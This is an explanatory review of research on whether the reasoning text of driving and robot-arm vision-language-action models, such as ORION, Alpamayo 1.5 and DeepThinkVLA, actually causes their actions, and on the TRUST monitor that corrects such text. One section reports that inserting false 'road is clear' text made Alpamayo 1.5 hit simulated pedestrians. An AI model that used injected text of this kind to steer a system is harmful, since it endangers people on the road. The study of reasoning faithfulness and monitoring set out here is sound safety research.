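Two studies measured how well driving models' text matched their actions and how editing the text affected their driving. One was by Nguyen and colleagues at Uber, who built VLADriveBench, and the other by Manalu and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university. In each study, the meaning of the text had little effect on the driving of the model whose text matched its actions best. It had the most effect on Alpamayo 1.5, whose text matched its driving poorly.

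### How the text reaches the path

AutoVLA generates its reasoning and then the path in one sequence, as ECoT does. Each token in the path stands for a short movement.

ORION generates text that describes the scene, identifies the objects that matter and states what the car should do, in that order. Its language model then uses the images and this text to produce a planning token, the numerical summary mentioned earlier. According to *ORION* (2025), a separate planner turns this token into a path. The text can therefore influence the path only by changing the token.

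Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5, both from the chip maker NVIDIA, generate one sentence that links a decision to its cause, such as stopping because a pedestrian is on the crossing. A smaller network, the action expert, then computes the path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains that the action expert uses the language model's key-value cache, which holds the numbers the model stores as it processes the images, the car's recent motion and the reasoning. Both the words and the images can therefore directly influence the path, and training determines how much influence each has.

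NVIDIA also tried to avoid a weakness in ECoT's training text, which Gemini wrote after being given the robot's movements. NVIDIA's annotators identify possible causes from the two seconds before a decision, and only then watch the next six seconds to see what the driver did. Models such as GPT-5 produce most of the labels, following a similar procedure. The procedure keeps later events out of the reasons, but the annotators still have to guess why the driver acted.

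Manalu and colleagues treat the two Alpamayo models as identical except for the extra reinforcement learning (training by reward) that version 1.5 received. Nguyen and colleagues write that this training aimed to make the path agree with the text. But they note that version 1.5 also had more training data, and NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) lists a newer language model, so differences between the two models could have causes other than the extra reinforcement learning. NVIDIA has since released Alpamayo 2 Super, which has 34 billion parameters compared with version 1.5's 10 billion and may behave differently.

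### ORION: agreement without control

For VLADriveBench, Nguyen and colleagues put one important feature, such as a pedestrian or a red light, on an otherwise empty road in the CARLA driving simulator. Three language models then decided by majority vote whether each text the driving model produced called for speeding up, holding speed or slowing down. The team compared this label with the driving model's next target speed. They counted ambiguous cases as agreement if any reasonable reading of the text matched the action.

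ORION's text matched its action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the obstacle. Agreement was as low as 40% for Alpamayo-R1 and 13% for Alpamayo 1.5. By this measure, ORION's text looks like the best explanation of the three.

Text edits gave the opposite result. As the first section described, inserting a passage of ORION's own text shortened its predicted path by about 0.43 metres, whether or not the words were in order. Nguyen and colleagues picked the passage because ORION generated it while braking, but it describes a clear road and recommends keeping speed and staying in lane. The slowing therefore didn't match the passage's meaning even with the words in order. Changing the stated decision often didn't change the effect, while changing the generic description of the street did.

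The team noticed that the word "depicts" seemed especially influential. When they replaced the whole passage with repetitions of that word, the path became 0.846 metres shorter, almost twice the effect of the original passage.

They then repeated the test over more runs and added texts that call for braking. The middle column below shows the average change in how far ahead the path reaches after 3 seconds. The last column shows the average speed when ORION drove with the same text inserted at every step.

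| Text inserted on an empty street | Change in path | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ORION's own text, unaltered | 0 m | 6.45 m/s |
| The passage generated while braking | −0.426 m | 5.43 m/s |
| The same passage, shuffled | −0.417 m | 5.41 m/s |
| Pedestrian blocking the lane, slow down and stop | +0.187 m | 8.17 m/s |
| Red light, slow down and stop | +0.220 m | 8.18 m/s |
| "depicts" 3 times in each answer | +0.232 m | 8.18 m/s |
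| "depicts" 150 times in each answer | −3.716 m | 3.53 m/s |

If a supervisor had noticed a pedestrian and typed an order to stop, ORION would have made the car go faster. Repeating a meaningless word three times had about the same effect as the order. ORION's text influences its path, but not in a way anyone could predict by reading it. Testing in the CARLA simulator can't be the cause, because ORION's training data also came from CARLA.

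The text still matches the action, and as with the toy robot, it could help someone who can't see the road guess what the car would do.

### Alpamayo 1.5: text that moves the car

On the same empty street, Alpamayo 1.5's predicted path changed in the direction each sentence implied. A sentence about stopping for a stationary car shortened the path by an average of 0.391 metres at 2 seconds, and one about stopping for a pedestrian shortened it by 0.346 metres. A sentence about accelerating on a clear road lengthened it by 0.083 metres. With Alpamayo-R1, the two stopping sentences shortened the path by only 0.066 and 0.043 metres.

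The effect built up when the model drove with the stationary-car sentence inserted at every step. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less than it did with its own text (95% confidence interval 17.1 to 23.0), about a third of the route. With the pedestrian sentence, it travelled 14.9 metres less. The accelerating sentence had no clear effect, perhaps because the car was already driving freely.

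Nguyen and colleagues do not describe a shuffled version of these sentences. The sentences about stopping and accelerating had opposite effects, which rules out a general reaction to unfamiliar text, but the word "stop" alone might account for most of the stopping effect. It is also unclear whether the model would respond differently to a reason that doesn't justify stopping.

The low agreement figures for Alpamayo come partly from timing. Both versions tended to brake early and had slowed to a crawl well before they reached the obstacle, while the text still called for slowing down. The measure compares the text with the next change in speed, so it counted this as a mismatch. A passenger would probably have thought the text described the manoeuvre quite well.

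### When the obstacle is easy to see

The team then tested whether false text could make Alpamayo 1.5 hit an obstacle they had put on the road. At every step, they inserted a sentence saying that the road was clear and the car should accelerate. The model always stopped when it used its own text.

With the false text, the model hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, and the model never hit the car. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override weak visual evidence but not strong visual evidence.

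These runs clearly show that false text can cause a crash. They are weaker evidence that visibility determines the outcome, because cars and pedestrians also differ in other ways, such as how the model has learned to react to them. The two pedestrian positions don't resolve this either, since three crashes in four runs is practically the same result as four in four. A better test would vary the size or contrast of a single kind of obstacle.

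Still, a limit of this kind would fit the earlier results from robot arms, where the arm often moved toward a familiar object instead of the one in the instruction. It also means that testing a text edit on an empty road can overstate how much control a supervisor would have in traffic.

### Measuring a change in the path

Manalu and colleagues measured text edits on recordings of real driving instead of a simulator. Their main measure is average displacement error (ADE), the average distance between matching points on two paths:

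ADE = (1/H) · Σᵢ ‖wᵢ − w′ᵢ‖

Here wᵢ and w′ᵢ are the positions at the i-th point of each path, and H is the number of points. If two paths start together and drift steadily until they are 2 metres apart, the ADE is about 1 metre. Researchers normally use ADE to compare a model's path with a human driver's. Manalu and colleagues instead compare two paths from the same model, one with its own text and one with edited text, so a larger ADE means that the path changed more, not that the driving is worse.

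They changed the decision in the text in three ways: having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a fixed template, and replacing it with a decision from another scene. They also tested deleting the text and replacing it with filler. For each edit, they subtracted the change that a harmless paraphrase caused in the same scene, as described in the first section. The last column of the table shows the effect of blanking the cameras, for reference. All values are ADE in metres.

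| Model and recordings | Rewritten | Negated | Borrowed | Text deleted | Filler | Cameras blanked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.196 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.450 | 0.393 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.018 | 0.107 | 0.022 | 0.178 | 0.194 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.261 | 0.037 | 0.112 | 0.667 | 0.440 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.483 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.219 | 0.027 | 3.24 |
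| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.639 | 0.600 | 0.475 | 0.005 | 0.098 | 3.28 |

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text affected the path more than changing its meaning did. The negative value for ORION means a rewritten decision moved the path slightly less than a paraphrase did. Alpamayo-R1 responded to the rewritten decisions but much less to the other two kinds. Only Alpamayo 1.5 responded clearly to all three, and its largest response was 19.46% of the effect of blanking its cameras.

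Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning sentence changed the planned path about as much as paraphrasing it did. The model therefore plans much the same path without any written reasoning, although a contrary sentence can change the path. In most scenes, the images and the car's recent motion probably already determine the path, and the sentence agrees with them. If so, a supervisor could influence the car through text that doesn't normally determine what it does.

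### How small is 19%?

Manalu and colleagues read these percentages as a sign that text and path are weakly coupled. They may be right, but neither adjustment gives a clear scale for judging this.

Subtracting the paraphrase effect can understate the effect of meaning, because distances in different directions don't add up. Suppose the new wording moves a point 0.3 metres sideways and the new meaning moves it 0.4 metres forwards. The total shift is 0.5 metres, so subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.2, half the true effect of the meaning. The method is still cautious, because it avoids counting a model's random reaction to new words as an effect of meaning.

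Blanking the cameras shows how much the model depends on them, not how much the car's path should change if it followed the text. For example, if a car travelling at 10 metres per second brakes gently to a stop (at 2 metres per second squared) instead of holding its speed, its path over the 6.4 seconds that Alpamayo plans ahead changes by about 13.5 metres on average (ADE). But if the text changes a half-metre nudge around an obstacle from left to right, following it exactly changes the path by at most 1 metre.

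The edits included changes to speed and changes to direction, so an average of 0.639 metres could mean that the model followed many of the small steering changes, or that it mostly failed to respond to instructions to stop. Comparing the model's path after each edit with the path the edited text calls for would show which.

### Left, right and the bend in the road

The team also checked whether each model's unedited text matched the direction of its path. For scenes where the text called for a move to the left or right, they recorded which side of the car's starting line the path ended on.

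AutoVLA's path ended on the side its text stated in 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes, in addition to the 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes reported earlier. On DriveLM, the median endpoints of its "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart. AutoVLA's input also includes a driving instruction, so its text and path could agree just because both follow that instruction.

Alpamayo 1.5 ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, both about what chance would give. The median endpoints of Alpamayo 1.5's "left" and "right" paths were 0.01 metres apart. Manalu and colleagues conclude that the stated direction provides almost no information about where the car goes.

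The shape of the road could explain much of this. Alpamayo gives its path in coordinates aligned with the car's initial heading. At 10 metres per second, the car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. On a bend with a radius of 1 kilometre, which a driver would hardly notice, a car that stays in its lane ends up about 2 metres to one side of that heading. On a straight road, a car that starts out pointing one degree away from the lane's direction and then follows the lane ends up about 1.1 metres to one side.

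These shifts are larger than a typical nudge within a lane. *Alpamayo-R1* defines such a nudge as temporary, so the car may be back in the centre of the lane before the path ends. In that case, if roads bend left and right equally often, a model that carried out every nudge correctly would still score about 50%. Manalu and colleagues illustrate two examples for Alpamayo 1.5, both nudges around obstacles, but their count covers any move left or right. The problem would be much smaller for proper turns, and AutoVLA's 7-metre gap suggests that many of its scenes were turns.

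The 71 of 155 result is therefore weak evidence that Alpamayo 1.5 ignores the directions in its own text. A fairer test would measure how far the car moves from the centre of its lane as it passes the obstacle. The text edits avoid the problem of bends, because both paths are on the same road. But ADE doesn't measure direction, so it can't show whether changing "left" to "right" moved the car to the right.

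### Removing the reason from the picture

Manalu and colleagues tested whether the object named in the text was a reason for the manoeuvre by erasing it from the camera images and running the model again. They prepared 157 cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They discarded images in which traces of the object remained, such as the glow of a tail light.

The new text never mentioned the erased object as if it were still there, so the text depends on what the cameras show. But the path didn't always match the new decision. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5's text changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while the path stayed almost the same. The team gives examples of this without counting them, so it's unclear how common it is.

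### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Nguyen and colleagues call Alpamayo 1.5's text "strongly causal" and Manalu and colleagues stress how weakly it affects the path, but their measurements are closer than these descriptions suggest. In VLADriveBench, inserting a sentence changed a single prediction by only 0.391 metres at 2 seconds, whereas braking at 2 metres per second squared would have shortened the path by 4 metres. The 20-metre difference built up because Nguyen and colleagues inserted the same sentence at every step, so each small reduction in speed affected the next prediction. Manalu and colleagues changed one prediction at a time.

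Both kinds of test are useful. A supervisor who corrects one sentence should expect a small change in the model's driving. But a model that repeats the same mistake in its text at every step could go badly off course, even if each sentence has little influence.

The settings also differed. Both Alpamayo models were trained on real driving, so CARLA's simulated images were unlike their training data. Nguyen and colleagues think this probably made the models rely less on vision and more on the text, so they treat their effect sizes as upper limits. PhysicalAI-AV's input is similar to the training data, so its results are better evidence about ordinary driving.

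VLADriveBench tested only text about speed, while the KAIST edits covered speed and steering. Alpamayo 1.5 may respond better to words about braking than about direction. Reporting the two kinds of edit separately on the same recordings would show whether it does.

### The decoupling hypothesis

In an earlier study, *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) proposed the more general Reasoning–Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, which holds that current training makes reasoning a by-product of planning and not a cause of it. They trained several driving models on about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving data, and varied what each model received. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for these examples after receiving the path the human driver took.

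The team's main model, with written reasoning, scored 92.56 on nuPlan's planning measure. A version without written reasoning scored 92.58, and one with neither reasoning nor camera images scored 92.92. Keeping the reasoning and images but removing the text that described the car's motion and destination lowered the score to 54.56.

The score of the model without images shows that the task needed very little understanding of the scene. The scores cover the next 3 seconds, when a car's position depends largely on its current speed and direction. Neither images nor reasoning could add much, so equal scores don't prove that reasoning would be useless when a child runs into the road.

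Song and colleagues also changed the inputs of trained models. In one test, they replaced the decision in the model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39. (This test intervened on a trained model's reasoning, although Manalu and colleagues write that the study did not.) In another, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they tested, the text was still correct but the path followed the mirrored motion. For example, the text gave correct reasons for a left turn while the path turned right.

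The mirrored-motion test is the strongest evidence for the hypothesis, because the text and the path clearly stopped matching. The team's measurements of attention, the weight the network gives each part of its input, are less convincing. In the final layer, 27% of the path's attention went to the car's motion and destination and 19% to the reasoning, but in the middle layers the reasoning got slightly more, 21% against 18%.

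The hypothesis fits AutoVLA and ORION well. Alpamayo 1.5 shows that it isn't true of every driving model, since three different ways of changing the decision moved its path. The difference may lie in what training rewards. Song and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, and the text remained disconnected, but they rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and a correct format. *Alpamayo-R1* describes a reward for agreement between text and path, which improved that agreement by 37%. (A section below covers training of this kind.)

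### CausalDriveBench: understanding the scene and planning a path

A model's text could also be a poor guide because the model doesn't know which parts of a scene matter. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 7,285 questions about real street scenes. It sorts visible objects by their effect on the car. A green light is "active" if the car is moving because of it. A pedestrian waiting at a crossing is "dormant" because the car would brake if the pedestrian stepped into the road. A parked car well out of the way is a "distractor".

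The best of the 13 models tested answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for random guessing. Models that did better on the questions didn't generally predict more accurate paths. Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores was about −0.1. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions.

Chembu and colleagues conclude that language and planning are "statistically decoupled". But with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.5. A correlation between models also doesn't show whether text affects the path within any one of them, because a model could give bad answers and still base its path on them.

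Another part of the benchmark comes closer to answering that question. The researchers gave each model a changed premise, such as a light turning red, and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed almost the same in 98.7% of cases. WiseAD, the best model on this test, changed its path appropriately in 48.7% of cases.

The researchers also edited Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning text, and the result conflicts with both studies above. In a scene where the car was accelerating through a green light, they replaced the reasoning with five different texts, including an order to brake for a red light and orders to turn left and right. The path didn't change, even when they hid the images and the car's recent motion from the model.

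Strong visual evidence could explain the result with the cameras on, but not with the images hidden, when Alpamayo 1.5 should have had little information besides the text. Perhaps the new text never reached the action expert, which uses the stored cache rather than the words. Nguyen and colleagues recomputed the cache after each edit and checked that it matched what the model would have produced by itself. Chembu and colleagues mention no such check in their description of the experiment.

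The input was also unusual for this model. NVIDIA tested Alpamayo 1.5 only with images taken ten times a second, but these scenes came from nuScenes, a set of street recordings that the benchmark samples twice a second. Because the result comes from one scene and these questions remain open, it should count for much less than the other two studies.

### Text that steers can also mislead

If a car's text can steer it, mistakes in the text can misdirect the car, and new text can correct it. Nguyen and colleagues found both effects on a quiet suburban road with no obstacles. Alpamayo 1.5 generated text about speed bumps and animals that weren't there, got stuck and failed to finish the route in all four attempts. When the researchers inserted the sentence about accelerating on a clear road, it finished every time.

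ORION doesn't have this problem, but its text is often wrong. In a manual check of 126 outputs, 14.3% contradicted themselves, compared with less than 0.2% for Alpamayo. As ORION approached a pedestrian standing in its lane, 50% to 72% of its texts mentioned things that weren't there, depending on the distance. A car that followed such text would be dangerous. ORION's text doesn't affect its path, so these errors don't change how it drives, but nobody can use the text to correct the path either.

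Training a model to follow its text may also weaken its reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 answered only 36.9% of the CausalDriveBench questions correctly, while Cosmos-Reason-2, a general-purpose model from the same family as its language part, scored 70.6%. Chembu and colleagues suspect the cause is the reward for agreement between text and path, which may discourage reasoning that doesn't fit ordinary driving. They call this a hypothesis and base it on three models with different rewards. Alpamayo 1.5 also scored below random guessing, and the benchmark counts answers in the wrong format as errors, so formatting rather than reasoning may explain part of the gap.

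Checking the text before the car acts on it would help, but a person would be too slow. In road tests, Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to produce its text and path. Nguyen and colleagues suggest automatic checks for invented objects, or designs that limit what the text can do in dangerous situations. For instance, a car could let its text slow it down but never override a camera-based decision to stop. That rule might have prevented the crashes with pedestrians, but it wouldn't have helped on the suburban road, where the text held the car back for no reason.

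## DeepThinkVLA: two studies that edited the same robot's reasoning

Two groups have edited the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, a policy that controls a robot arm, in much the same way as the driving studies. Trinh and colleagues found that when the robot had the wrong instruction, a correct reasoning trace raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points. Karnik and colleagues made the robot's traces far more accurate, but its success rate didn't improve, and it did as well with gibberish as with a true description of the scene. Much of this conflict can be explained by whether the text contained information the robot couldn't already get from its cameras and instruction, though one pair of results is harder to explain.

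### How DeepThinkVLA learned to write

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters, from π0-FAST. Before each action chunk, it generates a short reasoning trace one token at a time. It then computes the whole chunk at once, as ten steps of seven numbers each. All 70 numbers can depend on the camera images, the instruction and the full trace, but as with ECoT, nothing in the architecture forces them to depend on the trace.

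A typical trace gives the positions of the relevant objects and ends with the next subgoal, such as picking up a wine bottle. To make training examples, software found the moments in each demonstration when the gripper opened or closed. A large vision-language model received the images from those moments and wrote a description and a subgoal for each. Its prompt required the subgoal to match the change between one image and the next, so the model had information about what the robot was about to do, as Gemini did when it wrote ECoT's training text. A smaller model then wrote the text for the frames in between.

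Next came reinforcement learning in simulation. An attempt earned a reward for completing the task and a small one for text in the right format. The policy made several attempts at each task, and training compared each attempt's reward R with the rest of its group:

advantage = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

If six of ten attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +0.8 and each failure about −1.2, ignoring the format reward. Training makes every token in a successful attempt more likely, including both text and movement. If the text wrongly describes the gripper as holding the butter, but the robot still gets the butter into the basket, training reinforces the false description too. The reward encourages the policy to use its text only where doing so helps it succeed, although Yin and colleagues present this training stage as a way to tie actions causally to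 reasoning.

### Empty text and random text

Most tests of DeepThinkVLA use LIBERO, the simulated tabletop tasks from earlier sections. LIBERO's standard version has four suites of ten tasks each. The table's descriptions follow Trinh and colleagues' reading of the task files. The success rates are from Yin and colleagues, who replaced the policy's text in a version that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

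| Suite | Its ten tasks | Own text | Empty text | Random text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Different goals, such as opening a drawer or turning on the stove, all possible in one shared scene | 96.8% | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Spatial | Putting one of two identical bowls on a plate, from a different starting layout in each task | 97.2% | 97.2% | 94.4% |
| Object | Putting one object in a basket, in a different scene for each task | 99.0% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
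| Long | Mostly two-part tasks, spread over nine scenes | 94.2% | 93.6% | 87.8% |

Emptying the reasoning text made almost no difference, while replacing it with random text sharply reduced performance on the Goal suite. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy follows a coherent trace when it has one and otherwise falls back on habits it learned from the images. This explanation fits the empty-text result better than the random-text result, since random text isn't coherent either and should have triggered the same fallback. Random words may be harder for the network to ignore than an empty slot.

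The text helped mostly during training. A version that never learned to write text succeeded 93.8% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 97.0% for the full policy. The full policy still scored 96.5% when its text was emptied. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that learning to generate reasoning improves a policy's internal representations. *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models* proposes a way to train policies to skip the text at run time and keep the benefit. Speed is a strong reason to skip it, since DeepThinkVLA runs eight times as fast without its text.

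The text helped more when Yin and colleagues restricted the robot's joints, so that familiar movements no longer always worked. Before reinforcement learning, the policy succeeded 64.8% of the time with its text and 60.5% without it. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 72.6% and 68.8%. Reinforcement learning therefore improved the policy with or without the text, while the text's benefit went from 4.3 points to 3.8. Yin and colleagues treat this experiment as their strongest evidence that reinforcement learning turned "fake reasoning" into reasoning that guides the arm, but these results don't support that claim.

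### One right text and one wrong one

Trinh and colleagues ran their main experiment on the Goal suite, where only language identifies the task. A program replaced each object name in the trace with one drawn at random from a list of 29 and left the other words unchanged. For example, in one attempt at turning on the stove, the edited trace ended with an instruction to turn the knob on the cream cheese.

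They applied this swap to the trace and the instruction in four combinations, with 600 attempts at each.

| Instruction | Trace | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, generated from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | A correct trace, inserted | 59.3% |

The robot had the same wrong instruction in the last two rows, so the 47.8-point gap between them comes from the trace. Success rose on all ten tasks, by 10 points for putting the wine bottle on the rack and up to 86.7 points for turning on the stove. If the trace had no effect, the chance of all ten rising would be 1 in 1,024. If we treat the ten tasks as a sample of similar tasks, the estimated average gain is between about 29 and 67 points. Among the robot arms covered so far, this is the clearest case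 of a trace's content changing what the robot achieves.

Trinh and colleagues had expected a larger effect. Before the run, they recorded the hypothesis that the trace, not the instruction, determines which object the policy acts on, and they predicted that a correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. Success fell 38.0 points short of the normal rate, which falsified the prediction by their own criteria. The trace therefore carries much of the information about the goal, but not nearly all of it.

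They don't show what makes up the 38 points. The wrong instruction may pull the arm towards the wrong object, or the policy may do badly whenever it has two conflicting texts. Testing an instruction with unusual wording that doesn't contradict the trace would help separate these explanations. The software that inserts the trace may also lower success. Only the second of the two rows used it, so if the software does lower success, the true benefit of a correct trace is larger than 47.8 points.

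Most of the swapped names refer to objects that aren't in the scene, so the wrong instruction often couldn't be carried out. The robot may be more likely to follow a correct trace over an impossible instruction than over a possible one. This uncertainty matters more for practical use than the previous one, because a person who gives a robot the wrong instruction will usually name something that is on the table. The team didn't test whether the missing objects affected the result.

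Trinh and colleagues had already measured the effect of swapped names before they designed the experiment, so the second row is an observation, not a planned test. The success rate with a wrong trace was 20.8 points below normal. They also recorded five attempts at the stove task with wrong traces. The robot succeeded in the three where the new name belonged to an object missing from the scene (a basket, a moka pot and milk). In the other two, the name was some form of "cream cheese", which was on the table. The robot went for the cream cheese both times and failed the task. Five attempts at one task are far too few to establish the pattern, but they suggest that a wrong name does most harm when the robot can act on it.

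In earlier runs on all four suites, swapping names in the trace lowered success by 19.3 points on Goal, 6.2 on Spatial, 4.7 on Long and 3.2 on Object. The drop was small where the scene largely determines the task. For example, eight of the nine Long scenes have only one task each, so a policy that recognises the scene needs little other information to identify the task.

Other edits had little effect in those runs. Reversing every direction word, so that "left" became "right", changed success by no more than 2.5 points on any suite. When another language model rewrote the traces to be plausible but wrong, overall success fell by only 0.5 points. Trinh and colleagues think the drop was small because the rewrites kept too many of the original object names.

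### TRUST: better text and the same success rate

Karnik and colleagues wanted to know whether a monitor could catch mistakes in the text and fix them before the robot moved. They built a system called TRUST around a value model, a separate network that estimates how likely a half-finished trace is to end up correct:

V(o, z₁…z_t) = P(the finished trace is correct | o, z₁…z_t)

Here o is the observation and z₁ to z_t are the tokens so far. To get training data, the team sampled six traces for each scene and kept the scenes where the traces contradicted one another. A vision-language model then judged each trace against the images. This produced 47,298 training examples for DeepThinkVLA.

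When V falls below a threshold, TRUST reweights the policy's ten most likely next tokens. The new probability of a token w is proportional to

π(w) · exp(β · g(w))

where π(w) is the policy's own probability, g(w) is the value model's log-odds of a correct trace if w comes next, and β sets the strength. With β at 10, the value used for this robot, small differences count for a lot. Suppose the policy gives "holding" a probability of 80% and "approaching" 20%, and the value model puts the chance of a correct trace at 50% after the first word and 57% after the second. The log-odds differ by about 0.3, which multiplies the odds of "approaching" by e³, or about 20. Its probability rises from 20% to 83%. The policy's own parameters never change.

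The judge found errors in 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's unsteered test traces. That may overstate the rate in ordinary use if the test scenes were also ones where the policy had contradicted itself. Yin and colleagues checked 1,000 generated traces themselves, and over 99% passed on points such as mentioning an object in the scene and a spatial relation. But they checked mainly for the right kinds of words, so a false trace could still pass.

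Steering raised the accuracy of claims about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of claims about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%. Accuracy didn't change significantly for spatial claims or for claims about object identity, which were already right 94.4% of the time. A model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether the claims were correct. TRUST was also trained on a model's labels, so it may partly have learned what such a model marks as correct rather than what is correct. The simulator records the positions of the gripper and the objects, so the team could have checked the claims about grasping without a model.

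Karnik and colleagues then ran the robot with and without steering on LIBERO-Plus, which changes conditions such as lighting and textures and adds distracting objects. DeepThinkVLA already completes nearly all of the standard tasks, so they are too easy for this test. Over 1,509 episodes, the success rate was 78.86% without steering and 78.26% with it. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. Those counts put the true change between roughly −2 and +1 percentage points, so the test was large enough to rule out a sizeable benefit.

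To find out why, the team replaced the text in another 100 episodes. Four of the edits reversed or changed one kind of claim and left the rest of the trace unchanged.

| Text given to the action step | Success | Edited chunks with a different gripper command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The policy's own | 86% | – |
| A true account | 89% | 19.1% |
| Grasp state reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identity changed | 87% | 25.8% |
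| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | 24.2% |
| Next action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

None of these success rates differs reliably from 86%, though with 100 episodes an effect of up to about 10 percentage points could go unnoticed. Even so, the policy does not appear to carry out its text. If it did, changing "grasp" to "release" should have ruined many attempts, but the robot succeeded slightly more often. On average, no edit changed the distance the gripper moved towards its target by more than 1.3 millimetres.

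The gripper commands did change, but no more for a reversed action than for gibberish. Some of those changes may have little to do with the words, because once a small difference has moved the arm, the gripper will close a little earlier or later than in the original run. Testing a harmless paraphrase would have shown how much change to expect from this alone, but the team's list of edits doesn't include one.

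### How often the gripper does what the text states

Karnik and colleagues also compared the robot's stated intentions with how its fingers moved. In the LIBERO-Plus runs without steering, 81% of traces mentioned grasping or releasing. They counted an intention as followed if the fingers moved more than 2 millimetres in the right direction during the next action chunk. This happened in 9.0% of cases, while the fingers moved the wrong way in 14.9% and barely moved in the other 76.1%.

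The 9.0% almost certainly understates how well the policy follows its text. A chunk lasts only ten steps, and the robot has to reach a bottle before it can pick it up. Each subgoal in the training text also covers the whole stretch until the gripper next opens or closes, so "Pick up the bottle" can be an accurate subgoal for several chunks in which the gripper shouldn't open or close.

A rough calculation gives a fairer maximum score. Trinh and colleagues' unedited Goal episodes averaged 117 steps, or about 12 chunks. If 81% of the traces mention grasping or releasing, each episode has nine or ten such traces. A simple pick-and-place task needs the gripper to close once and open once, so a policy that always followed its traces would score around 20%, or perhaps 40% if each movement spanned two chunks.

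The movements in the wrong direction are better evidence of a mismatch. When a trace mentioned releasing, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. But a keyword search could still miscount a trace that mentions a release planned for later. Comparing each stated intention with the next gripper movement, however much later it came, would give a more useful figure.

With TRUST, the gripper moved in the stated direction 14.0% of the time, up from 9.0%, and in the opposite direction 10.4% of the time, down from 14.9%. Overall, it moved about as often as before. The text may have begun to influence the gripper. But correcting the toy robot's text also raised agreement, without affecting its arm. Since success didn't improve, the text may only have become a better description of what the gripper was going to do anyway.

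### The same method in a car

Karnik and colleagues also applied TRUST to Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model whose path changed when other researchers edited its text. Steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. When a second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, re-scored 100 scenes, the rise was slightly smaller, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

This time the behaviour changed too, at least in difficult scenes. The team ran 888 simulated drives and singled out the 300 where the unsteered car strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded human route. In those 300, the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%, or from 46 drives to 32. Over all 888 drives, the rate fell from 16.22% to 15.32%, which is not a significant change. These rates mean that collisions in the other 588 drives rose from 98 to 104.

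The hard drives were the ones that had gone badly without steering, so some would probably have gone better on a second try anyway. The team's other method samples four complete traces and uses the one that the value model scores highest. On the same 300 drives, it reduced the car's greatest distance from the human route from 67.3 to 61.7 metres, most of the way to TRUST's 59.6, but left the collision rate at 15.33%. Luck on a second try is therefore a bigger concern for the distance results than for the collision results.

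There is also some evidence of how the text affected the driving. In the difficult drives, TRUST more than doubled the number of traces that called for braking, from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed lost just after such traces rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. But the car's average excess over the human driver's speed fell only from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second. Steering is still too slow for a moving car, taking about 2.3 seconds per decision, roughly 80% longer than the unsteered model.

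### Text that repeats what the robot already has

The simplest way to reconcile the two studies is that text matters when it carries information that the image and the instruction lack. In Trinh and colleagues' last condition, the scene allowed ten goals and the instruction named a wrong one, so the right goal appeared only in the trace. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction correct. TRUST mostly fixed claims about whether the gripper was holding something and what it should do next, which the action step can infer from its two cameras, one of them on the wrist. The action step may therefore have already had the correct information about the grasp when the text was wrong.

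This also explains why empty text reduces performance so little, and why swapped names did less harm in suites where the scene makes the task clear. It fits ECoT's 48-point gain from corrections too, if "lack" means what the policy has failed to work out rather than what is missing from the image. The cup was in the image, but the robot had misjudged its position.

A wrong trace hurt even when the image and the instruction were enough to do the task, which redundancy alone doesn't explain. The instruction and the trace nearly always agreed in training, so the policy may also have come to rely on both without having to learn which one to follow. Removing one would then do little harm because the other is still there, but contradicting one would create a conflict that the policy has rarely had to resolve. This would roughly produce the results on the Goal suite: 96.0% with no text, 76.5% with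 a wrong trace, 59.3% with a wrong instruction and 11.5% with both wrong. Similarly, deleting Alpamayo 1.5's sentence hardly mattered, but contradicting it did.

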